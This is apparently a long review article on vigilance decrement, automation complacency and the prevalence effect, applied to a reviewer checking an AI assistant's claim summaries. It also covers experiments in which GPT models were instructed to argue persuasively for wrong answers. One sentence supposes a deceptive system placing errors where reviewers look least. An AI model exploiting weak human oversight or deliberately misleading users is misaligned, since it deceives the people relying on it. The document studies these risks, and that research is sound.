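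Suppose a watcher detects 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 10% of non-signals, but after an hour her mind wanders and she misses a quarter of everything, signals and non-signals alike. Her hit rate falls to 60% and her false alarm rate to 7.5%. Calculated from these rates, d′ (sensitivity) falls from 2.12 to 1.69 and c (caution) rises from 0.22 to 0.59. She appears to have become less sensitive and more cautious, although her sensitivity and caution haven't changed while she is looking.

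### Event rate

Some of the disagreement came from differences in the tasks, including the event rate. An "event" is anything the watcher has to judge, whether or not it is a signal, and the event rate is the number of events per minute. In 1964 Jerison and Pickett gave people 15 signals over an 80-minute session. At five events a minute, people detected about 90% of the signals, with no decline over the session. At a faster rate, they detected about 30%, and their performance declined. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, gives the faster rate as 15 events a minute, but the signal probability she reports for it (0.62%) implies about 30 a minute.

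Reece points out that because the experiment sped up events but kept the number of signals the same, signals also became a smaller share of events, down from 3.7%. People might have detected fewer signals because signals were rarer rather than because events came faster.

Raja Parasuraman avoided this problem in an experiment in the late 1970s. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute, with twice as many signals at the faster rate. He also varied whether people had to rely on memory. In one task, they listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, which didn't require remembering earlier sounds. In the other, they listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, so they had to remember what the usual one sounded like. The criterion became stricter in all four combinations of task and rate, but d′ fell only when people had to remember the usual tone and the sounds came at the faster rate.

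See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of the conditions. The average effect was 0.71 relative to the spread of the scores. They concluded that sensitivity declines in many kinds of task, including slow tasks and tasks that make no demands on memory. Event rate still mattered, but its effect depended on the type of material and the comparison people had to make.

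### When signals become more common

*Signal Probability and Vigilance* (Baddeley and Colquhoun, 1969) isolated the effect of signal frequency. People saw a row of six disks every two seconds for 40 minutes and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. This signal appeared in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the displays, depending on which of five groups a person was in.

When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also made more false alarms. They were more willing to report a signal whether or not one was present, which means their criterion was laxer (a lower c). Their sensitivity (d′) did not depend on how common signals were. Klein and Feltmate describe the criterion as moving from liberal to conservative as signals became more common. That must be backwards, because they also report that hits and false alarms both increased, and a more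 conservative criterion would reduce both.

Over the 40 minutes, people's criterion instead became somewhat stricter, especially in the groups with few signals, while d′ held steady. One explanation is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate discuss, supports this explanation. On this view, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment to the rarity of signals, though it still leads people to miss more of them.

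Practice can give people the wrong expectation of how often signals will appear. In experiments that Reece reviews, Colquhoun and Baddeley gave people a practice session with signals on either 18% or 2% of events, then a longer test with one of the same two rates. People who had practised with more signals detected more in the test at either rate. Detection fell most over time in the two groups whose rate changed between practice and test. Expecting too many signals could explain the fall in the group that went from 18% to 2%, but not in the group that went from 2% to 18%, so there must also have been another cause.

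Reece tested the idea directly by making signals more common as the session went on. Her listeners' criterion became less strict, and their detection fell less than a control group's. This suggests that lost sensitivity was not the only problem.

### Why the dispute has lasted

Many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate. For example, a watcher's true d′ might stay at 3.5 while she becomes less willing to report a signal. Her hit rate falls from 79% in the first half of the watch to 66% in the second, and her true false alarm rate falls from 0.35% to 0.10%. If each half contains 200 non-signals, she may well raise no false alarms in either. A researcher who applies the usual correction for zeros would then record a false alarm rate of 0.25% for both halves. The estimate of d′ would fall from about 3.6 to 3.2, and the researcher would wrongly report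 a loss of sensitivity.

Swets and Kristofferson recognised this risk in 1970 and recommended weaker signals and aiming for a false alarm rate above 2%. But at a 1976 symposium, a vigilance researcher objected that a task altered to induce false alarms might no longer be a good test of sustained attention. Watchers in real jobs, after all, often raise very few false alarms.

Thomson and colleagues later found a way to elicit false alarms without asking for them. People watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words were all ordinary objects. For a second group, they also included a few "lures", such as the names of animals without four legs. When the researchers compared the target words only with the lures, people's criterion for responding became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall. When the researchers pooled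 the lures with the easy words, the same data seemed to show a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues concluded that much of the evidence for falling sensitivity might instead reflect a change in criterion. Critics replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The criterion explanation applies best to short or easy tasks with hardly any false alarms. Jane Mackworth's watchers made no fewer false alarms at the end than at the start, so a stricter criterion alone can't explain their results.

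Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. Detection falls within about three minutes, so researchers can measure the decline several times in one session. They would still have to adjust the instructions or rewards to get enough false alarms, which nobody had reported doing at the time of the proposal.

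A newer method can also detect lapses of the kind Jerison and Pickett proposed. Researchers vary the strength of the signals and plot how often people report signals of each strength. If people lose sensitivity, the curve becomes flatter, because they distinguish strong signals from weak ones less well. If they become stricter, the curve shifts towards stronger signals. If their attention sometimes lapses, they miss some of even the strongest signals, so the top of the curve drops.

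The first study to apply this method to the decrement found all three changes. Other researchers applied it to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, and found evidence of lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues report that only lapses and a stricter criterion have been robust findings in later studies using the method. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls in any task, and want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid the known artefacts.

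### Why does detection fall?

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource. This is supported by evidence that detection often falls further when the task is more demanding, and that lack of sleep makes the fall worse. But researchers have usually described the resource in rather abstract terms. One recent proposal is that it is the glucose available to active brain cells, backed up by glycogen reserves. Hemmerich and colleagues think this needs more evidence before anyone can treat it as a cause. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, because a short conversation leaves little time to replenish the resource.

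Other researchers argue that the work is too easy, so people get bored and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. People report more mind-wandering as a task goes on, and in some experiments they perform better when the task is more varied or when they have a second task. This evidence conflicts with the idea that more demand always worsens performance. A moderate load might be best, and one experiment found a clear decline under low and high loads but not under an intermediate one. Hemmerich and colleagues, some of whom worked on that experiment, note that the result does not always replicate.

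Resource-control theory is an attempt to reconcile the two views. According to this theory, the amount of mental resource stays constant, but people become less able to keep it on the task, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. Hemmerich and colleagues find some initial support for the theory but say that few studies have tested it, and that it does not explain very clearly why control weakens.

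Motivation might be the missing reason. In opportunity-cost theories, people weigh the value of continuing a task against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it. After half an hour with few signals, continuing to look seems less worthwhile. This could explain why urging Mackworth's watchers to try harder did nothing, because it did not change what they stood to gain. Rewards improve detection, but only briefly. The radar operators had a great deal to gain and their detection still declined, so high stakes are not enough to prevent the problem.

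Klein and Feltmate see some truth in each of these explanations and expect several to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. They doubt that any single theory will explain everything. A job designer who makes the work easier could therefore help an overloaded person but harm a bored one.

### From clock hands to AI summaries

The insurance reviewer's work differs from Mackworth's task in ways that should help her. A summary stays on the screen until she has dealt with it, whereas a double jump is over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay visible. She also controls her own pace, which can improve performance. At 200 summaries in an eight-hour day, she judges one every 2.4 minutes. Jerison and Pickett found no decline in their slow condition, even though it presented events 12 times as fast as that.

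None of this shows that she is safe, because the classic experiments provide little evidence about slow work that requires thought. Of the conditions that See and colleagues classified, only four combined a slow event rate with letters, digits or other symbols. One showed no loss of sensitivity, and the other three showed an average loss of 0.78. Symbols in these experiments could be as simple as a blurry digit, which is far simpler than a page of prose. The animal-word experiment did require people to consider a word's meaning, but a reviewer checking whether a policy had lapsed must combine several facts and perhaps consult a second document.

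Task complexity has had inconsistent effects. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. Their watchers still missed many signals, so detection can be poor even when it does not decline.

Results from realistic work are also mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time, and suggest that the high stakes may be the reason. The result could be explained equally well by the fact that an X-ray image stays in view while the reader examines it. But drivers who supervise automated cars do get worse at detecting critical events over time. Driving is more like the clock test than mammogram reading is, because the events come without warning and soon pass.

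A decline in detection measured in a newcomer's first hour may not persist over repeated sessions. Reece tested people on five consecutive days, and their detection declined within the session on each of the first three days but stayed level on the last two. This is weak evidence because her control groups had only four people each.

On balance, these findings suggest that the reviewer is more likely to become more reluctant to flag errors, or to stop checking properly, than to lose the ability to recognise an error in front of her. Checking properly includes opening the claim file. If she reads a whole summary but leaves the file closed, she will miss a plausible wrong date, just as a watcher who has turned away from the clock will miss a signal. Unlike that watcher, she can still flag a summary that sounds odd, so her lapses would not show up as a complete absence of responses.

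Testing whether detection changes during a long session would require errors that are equally common and equally hard to spot throughout. The video experiment by Møller and colleagues, for example, can't show an effect of time, because the assistant gave its deliberately false answers only in the last of three rounds. Any change in detection could have come from the new errors, the good answers people had just received, or tiredness.

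An employer could log when the reviewer opens a file, which would help distinguish errors she missed without opening the file from errors she opened the file for but didn't flag. But she sees only about 25 summaries an hour, and at an error rate of 5%, one or two of them contain errors. The employer would need about 40 working days of her decisions to collect 50 errors for each hour of her day. Over that time she would also learn how reliable the assistant is, and her checking might change for that reason alone.

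## Why are rare failures of a reliable system missed?

A reviewer can be rested and attentive and still miss an AI system's errors because she has learned that they are rare. One cause is automation complacency, in which she stops checking the evidence that would reveal an error, such as the claim file behind a summary. Another is the prevalence effect, in which she opens the file but, because she rarely finds errors, stops searching sooner or needs more evidence to decide that something is wrong.

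### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and people had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

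After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so the vigilance decrement alone can't explain the difference. When people didn't also have to manage steering or fuel, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

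A person who is steering has to look away from that task to check a gauge, while a person with no other task gives up nothing by looking. If the automation's reliability keeps changing, the person steering has a reason to keep checking. Some people in the constant-reliability condition had automation with low reliability, so how steady the reliability was may have mattered as well as how high it was.

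Checking can also take a lot of effort for someone with only one task. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine simulated patients in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Each patient's list of medicines included one serious prescribing error. Students missed 49.1% of these errors when they had no alert system and 8.3% when a system gave correct alerts. When the system failed to warn them about the error, they missed 77.8%. They could have caught these errors by checking a drug reference built into the software, as the researchers had told them always to do. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference.

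The alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them, so a long run of good performance can't explain why the students relied on them. The researchers had described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that description may have been enough to make the students trust them. Each time the system was wrong, it also gave a false warning about a safe medicine, so some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had found the problem.

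The insurance reviewer has only one task, but opening a file takes time, so her situation is more like the students' than like that of the people who only had to watch gauges. Experience in the job may not protect her, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Rare targets in plain view

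The prevalence effect also occurs without automation. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools against a noisy background, an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

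*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener's image, unlike a double jump on Mackworth's clock, stays in view until she moves on. People in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment could have kept looking for the tools they missed.

People miss rare failures partly because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked directly at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. People also become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a target, so hits and false alarms both fall. Baddeley and Colquhoun found the same reluctance with their rows of disks.

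Some misses are slips, in which a person answers "no" too quickly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites an experiment by Fleck and Mitroff in which people missed fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. But it also cites one by Hout and colleagues in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones, even though slips were very unlikely and nobody could end a search early. Slips and early stopping therefore can't explain all of the misses.

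In the insurance office, the reviewer might open a file, check the accident date and the sum claimed, and close it before reaching the policy terms. She might also notice that two documents give different policy dates but assume there is a harmless explanation.

The rarity of a particular kind of error matters too. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see, but the result suggests that a reviewer who sees wrong dates every day could be good at spotting them and still often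 miss an omitted policy lapse, which she sees twice a year.

### Cancers in the screening queue

Laboratory volunteers have little reason to care whether they find a tool. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists doing their real job. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They added the test cases slowly enough that cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% of cases to about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned that it was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. None reported recognising a test case.

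Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. This time, half of the cases showed cancer.

| | Routine screening (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in routine screening. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible.

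Treating each column as the work of a single reader gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a criterion (c) of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory. With so few cases, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The change in criterion is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits the laboratory research. Radiologists seem to have needed more evidence to report a cancer when cancers were rare.

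The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on them. But the radiologists in the laboratory knew that researchers were measuring their performance, and their false alarms didn't cause healthy women to be called back for more tests. Either fact could have made them readier to report a cancer. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to run. In the clinic, radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at realistic prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal cases.

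In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, researchers who studied cancer screening suggest that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. They chose the study's test cases, though, so its 30% miss rate is not an estimate of how many cancers the hospital normally missed. Other studies have found that newly trained airport security officers and drivers also miss targets more often when they are rare, although Hadjipanayi and colleagues also cite some contrary findings.

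### The work that automation leaves for people

As an automated system improves, its failures become rarer and harder to watch for. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can, and leave operators to monitor the automation and do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

People are poor at watching for rare events, so designers add alarms. Someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working, and Bainbridge argued that an operator won't monitor the alarms effectively if they have worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

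Even an operator who keeps watching may be unable to judge what she sees. A company often installs a computer because it can use more information than a person and decide faster. The operator can't check those decisions as they happen, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task. The insurance reviewer can check the assistant's work because she can compare a summary with its file. Her task would be closer to impossible if the assistant estimated the risk of fraud from patterns in a million past claims.

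Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge noted the concern that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned the process by running it manually, and that later operators would never have that experience. A reviewer who has rarely read a full claim file in the past year may miss the problem in one.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When a language model misreads a policy and summarises it in fluent prose, the error is hard to notice.

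She argues from earlier studies and industrial examples, and she overstated one point. She wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening, but Jerison and Pickett's participants watched effectively for 80 minutes when events came slowly. Her argument about skills and judgement does not depend on that limit.

### When it makes sense to check less

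The word "complacency" suggests that the person did something wrong. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A pilot can't look at the fuel gauge and the engine display at the same time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To judge whether she was complacent, researchers therefore need to know how often she should have checked each instrument, not just that she missed a failure.

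*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this measure, people in earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

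A simple calculation shows when checking less is reasonable. Suppose it takes the insurance reviewer two minutes to check a summary against its file, a check catches 60% of errors, and each error she misses costs the insurer 100 minutes of work later. If 5% of summaries contain errors, the average check saves:

0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3 minutes

This is more than the two minutes a check takes, so checking saves time overall. At an error rate of 1%, the average check saves only 0.6 minutes, which is less than it takes. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2 ÷ (0.60 × 100), or about 3.3%. The table shows the effect of checking all 200 of a day's summaries.

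| | 5% error rate | 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 400 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Errors present | 10 | 2 |
| Errors caught, on average | 6 | 1.2 |
| Later work avoided | 600 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Net result | 200 minutes saved | 280 minutes lost |

If the assistant improves from the first error rate to the second, a reviewer who stops checking will catch fewer errors but save her employer time. She has even more reason to check less if she has other duties, since a two-minute check could make her miss a deadline. This may be why people in the flight simulator monitored the automation well only when they had nothing else to do.

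The sampling model, by contrast, implies that the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. The two results are compatible if checking was worthwhile at every reliability level in the simulation, as it is for the reviewer at any error rate above 3.3%.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

An average loss of 100 minutes per error may cover both misspelt street names and wrongly refused claims. At a 1% error rate, a two-minute check of a summary is worthwhile if an error in it would lose more than about 333 minutes. The reviewer should therefore keep checking large or complicated claims even if she stops checking the rest.

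The calculation also leaves out losses to anyone but the insurer. Suppose an error loses a claimant the equivalent of another 400 minutes. The total loss is then 500 minutes, and a check at the 1% error rate is worth three minutes instead of 0.6. The insurer has no financial reason to pay for that check unless the claimant can make the insurer cover the loss. The reviewer may have even less incentive to check, because she spends the two minutes herself and may never hear about the error.

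Even if the reviewer is right to stop checking at a 1% error rate, a software update could later raise the rate to 5%. If nobody told her, she would not find out, because she no longer checks the summaries. If she instead checked 20 random summaries a day, which would take 40 minutes, she would find an error about once every eight working days at a 1% error rate. At 5%, she would find about three a week, which should make her suspicious. While the assistant is working well, these checks take more time than they save, so they are useful mainly for alerting her if the error rate rises.

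People may be too reassured by a good record. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss near Doncaster, England, in which a railway team had walked back from a work site while trains were still running. Nothing had gone wrong, so they assumed they could do the same after lunch. But they could learn very little from one safe walk about a danger that might appear only occasionally.

Errors may also cluster. Suppose ten of the day's 200 summaries concern flood damage, and each of those has a 15% chance of containing an error. The other 190 together contain half an error on average, so the overall rate is still 1%. Checking only the flood claims takes 20 minutes and saves an average of 90. If the same fault affects hundreds of summaries, finding the first error is worth far more than 100 minutes, because the insurer can then look for the others. A deceptive system could produce the most harmful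 clusters by concentrating errors where its reviewers look least.

The 60% catch rate can change too. If the reviewer gets out of practice and catches only 30% of errors, a check at a 5% error rate saves 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the time it takes. Skipping the check would then save time, but only because she had lost her skill by skipping earlier checks.

All of this assumes that people respond to the consequences of their mistakes as well as to how often failures occur. They do, but perhaps not enough. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for several kinds of target and gave them more points for finding the rarer ones. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same points, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. The points bought entries to a £25 lottery, so larger rewards might have had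 more effect. Earlier studies that Hadjipanayi and colleagues discuss disagree about whether rewards can restore detection of rare targets.

### Relying too little on a good system

People who miss a system's failures can also reject much of its good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that, in research on automated aids that diagnose problems, people generally depend on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. This widens the gap between how much they use the aid and how much they should.

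In an earlier study, people steered a simulated ship with advice on which way to turn to avoid a collision. The advice was correct 87% of the time, but people followed it only 71% of the time. When they followed it, the ships passed more than twice as far apart as when they didn't. People had learned a navigation rule, which was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. They followed the advice 89% of the time when it agreed with this rule and 63% of the time when it went against it.

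Following 87% of the advice would not have been ideal either. Suppose a person has to turn left or right and can't tell which advice is wrong. If she always follows the aid, she is correct 87% of the time. If she follows a random 87% of the advice, she is correct about 77% of the time, because most of the advice she rejects is good. If she follows a random 71%, she is correct about 66% of the time. Rejecting advice helps only if she can tell to some extent when the aid is wrong.

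Some people reject automation for reasons mostly unrelated to its accuracy. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual control. She connected this with how much skill matters to the people doing the job. Workers who only monitor a machine lose status as well as practice.

Peters and Scharlau's participants followed nearly half of the incorrect advice and also rejected some of the correct advice. The reviewer in the insurance office could make both kinds of mistake too. At a 1% error rate, ten of every 1,000 summaries contain errors and 990 are sound. Suppose she catches three of the ten but also sends back 50 of the sound ones. If her employer only tells her to trust the assistant more, she will probably send back fewer sound summaries but miss more errors. Telling her to trust it less would probably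 have the opposite effect.

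## Does repeated use teach people when to trust an assistant?

An employer has to know how reliable an assistant is before telling reviewers to trust it more or less, but reviewers might learn this themselves by using it. Recent experiments suggest that they will, up to a point, if they find out afterwards whether its answers were right. Without that feedback, people followed an assistant that had always been wrong about as often as one that had always been right.

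### Five conversations with an adviser

The main evidence comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), who ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers had picked questions that people find difficult, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

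Each participant then discussed five of the questions with what the instructions called "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not tell them about the model's instructions.

In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, twice or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

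In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never saw the correct answers. In both, the final question was one the student had felt unsure about.

| Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
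| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students followed the always-wrong adviser clearly less often than the always-right one. The comparisons with the mixed adviser were less certain, because each group had only about 40 students. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how often students followed it.

Even with feedback, 61% of students accepted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance rate at about 40%, since some students had little confidence in their own answers and would have switched anyway. When an adviser that had always been right argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students accepted it.

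The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the final question, they chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser could succeed only by talking the student out of a correct answer. About half of the students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer.

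| Adviser's record | Feedback | Switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

The final advice was always wrong. When the adviser had always been wrong before, students with feedback caught 79% of the final errors and students without it caught 52%. When the adviser had always been right before, students with feedback caught only 33%, compared with 62% for those without. Feedback taught students to doubt a bad adviser, but it also seems to have made them less likely to catch a good adviser's first mistake. The gap between 52% and 62% in the groups without feedback could easily be due to chance.

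Students changed their minds more often after conversations than after hints (42% against 17% overall). But an adviser's good record made its hints more persuasive by about as much as it did its conversations, at least on the study's main measure. Students may have learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful clue without coming to trust it more because they had talked to it.

### Trust as a running count

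A simple model shows why feedback matters so much. Suppose a person starts out with as much trust in an adviser as if they had already seen it give eight right answers and two wrong ones. Statisticians call this a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible level of accuracy is. Its average is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. Whenever the person learns whether an answer was right, they add it to the count:

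expected accuracy = (8 + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + all answers seen)

After four errors, the person expects the adviser to be right 57% of the time (8 ÷ 14). After four right answers, they expect 86% (12 ÷ 14), and after two of each, 71% (10 ÷ 14). A person who never learns which answers were right has no results to count, so their expectation stays at 80% whatever the adviser does.

These figures fall in the same order as the first experiment's results, although how often people switch is not the same as how accurate they think the adviser is. The model also shows why errors count for more than successes. Someone who expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time learns little from another right answer, so the first success raises the expectation by only 0.018, while the first error lowers it by 0.073. It would take 16 right answers in a row to undo four errors.

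A person with more experience changes their mind more slowly. If they start with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, their expectation is also 0.80, but four more errors lower it only to 0.77. Someone who has used an assistant happily for a year might therefore react much less to a bad week than a student who has just started using it.

Under the model, the students in the first experiment look more sensible. Their average confidence on the final question was 21%, on a scale where 0% meant having no idea, which is roughly a 60% chance of being right on a two-choice question. A student with that confidence who thought the adviser was right 57% of the time had little reason to prefer either their own answer or the adviser's.

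The third experiment is harder to explain this way. Students were 95% confident in their final answers, so they should have kept them even if they expected the adviser to be right 80% of the time. Many switched anyway, perhaps because the adviser's arguments convinced them. They also had good reason to doubt their own confidence. Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

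### What agreement can teach

A person without feedback can still see whether an adviser agrees with them. Suppose the user is right with probability u and the adviser with probability a, their errors are independent, and each question has two possible answers. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

The table shows how often three users would agree with a good adviser and with one that is only guessing.

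| | Adviser right 90% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User right 80% of the time | 74% | 50% |
| User right 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| User right 40% of the time | 42% | 50% |

Agreement is least informative for the people who most need advice. The first user agrees with the good adviser more often, so she can tell the two apart. The second agrees with both equally often and learns nothing from it. The third agrees more often with the adviser that is guessing, so he would draw the wrong conclusion if he took agreement as a sign of quality.

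Learning from agreement is also slow. Starting from even odds, the first user would need about 25 questions on average to favor the good adviser at odds of 20 to 1. With feedback on every question, she would need about eight.

Shi and colleagues found that people and models tend to fail on some of the same questions, so in practice their errors are unlikely to be independent. If a trick question leads the user and the assistant to the same wrong answer, the user may take their agreement as evidence that the assistant is reliable.

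Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had no chance to learn in this way. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, whatever its record. The researchers also chose two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong.

Two earlier studies found that people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback. In one, as Jones and colleagues describe it, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the years of historical events and then showed them an adviser's estimate and range. Such numbers give people a lot of information about the adviser. If an adviser dates the signing of the US Constitution to 1450, most people can tell that the adviser knows little history. An estimate of 1778 is close enough to match what a person half remembers, and a range from 1100 to 2020 is a sign that the adviser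 has no idea. An answer to a two-choice question is rarely so obviously wrong, and a language model can argue plausibly for either choice.

In the other study, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Such trust helps if the answers they agree on are mostly right, as they would be for the first user in the table. It would not have helped students who were right only half the time.

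### Rejecting a claim without doubting its source

Students without feedback could at first detect some false advice. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the correct answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one, across the first two experiments combined. On the final question in each experiment, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

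The difference seems to depend on how sure people are. Students felt confident about the early questions but unsure about the final one. Jones and colleagues combined suitable conversations from all four experiments and estimated that the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and 17 points among people who were 90% confident. People who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answers. Bare hints gave the truth no such advantage, so people probably noticed problems in the arguments for false answers.

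Some false answers are also hard to argue for. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, the models gave up in 8% of conversations where they had to argue for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to argue for a correct one.

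The students who resisted false claims did not then distrust the adviser that had made them. In the second experiment, students rated the always-right adviser as making fewer incorrect statements than the other two, but they followed all three equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. With feedback, students gave ratings that matched the advisers' records fairly well, but they could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them.

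People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they liked thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Advisers that flattered participants in their opening message were more likely to persuade them, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

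### Advice from other people

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The human advisers also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

| Adviser | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after a half-right record |
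|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 51% | 45% |

A good record made GPT-5 much more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. This may be because GPT-5 explained its answers better. Even when defending a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. A participant who read that explanation and then learned that the answer was correct might have attributed the answer to luck. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its record a better guide to its future answers.

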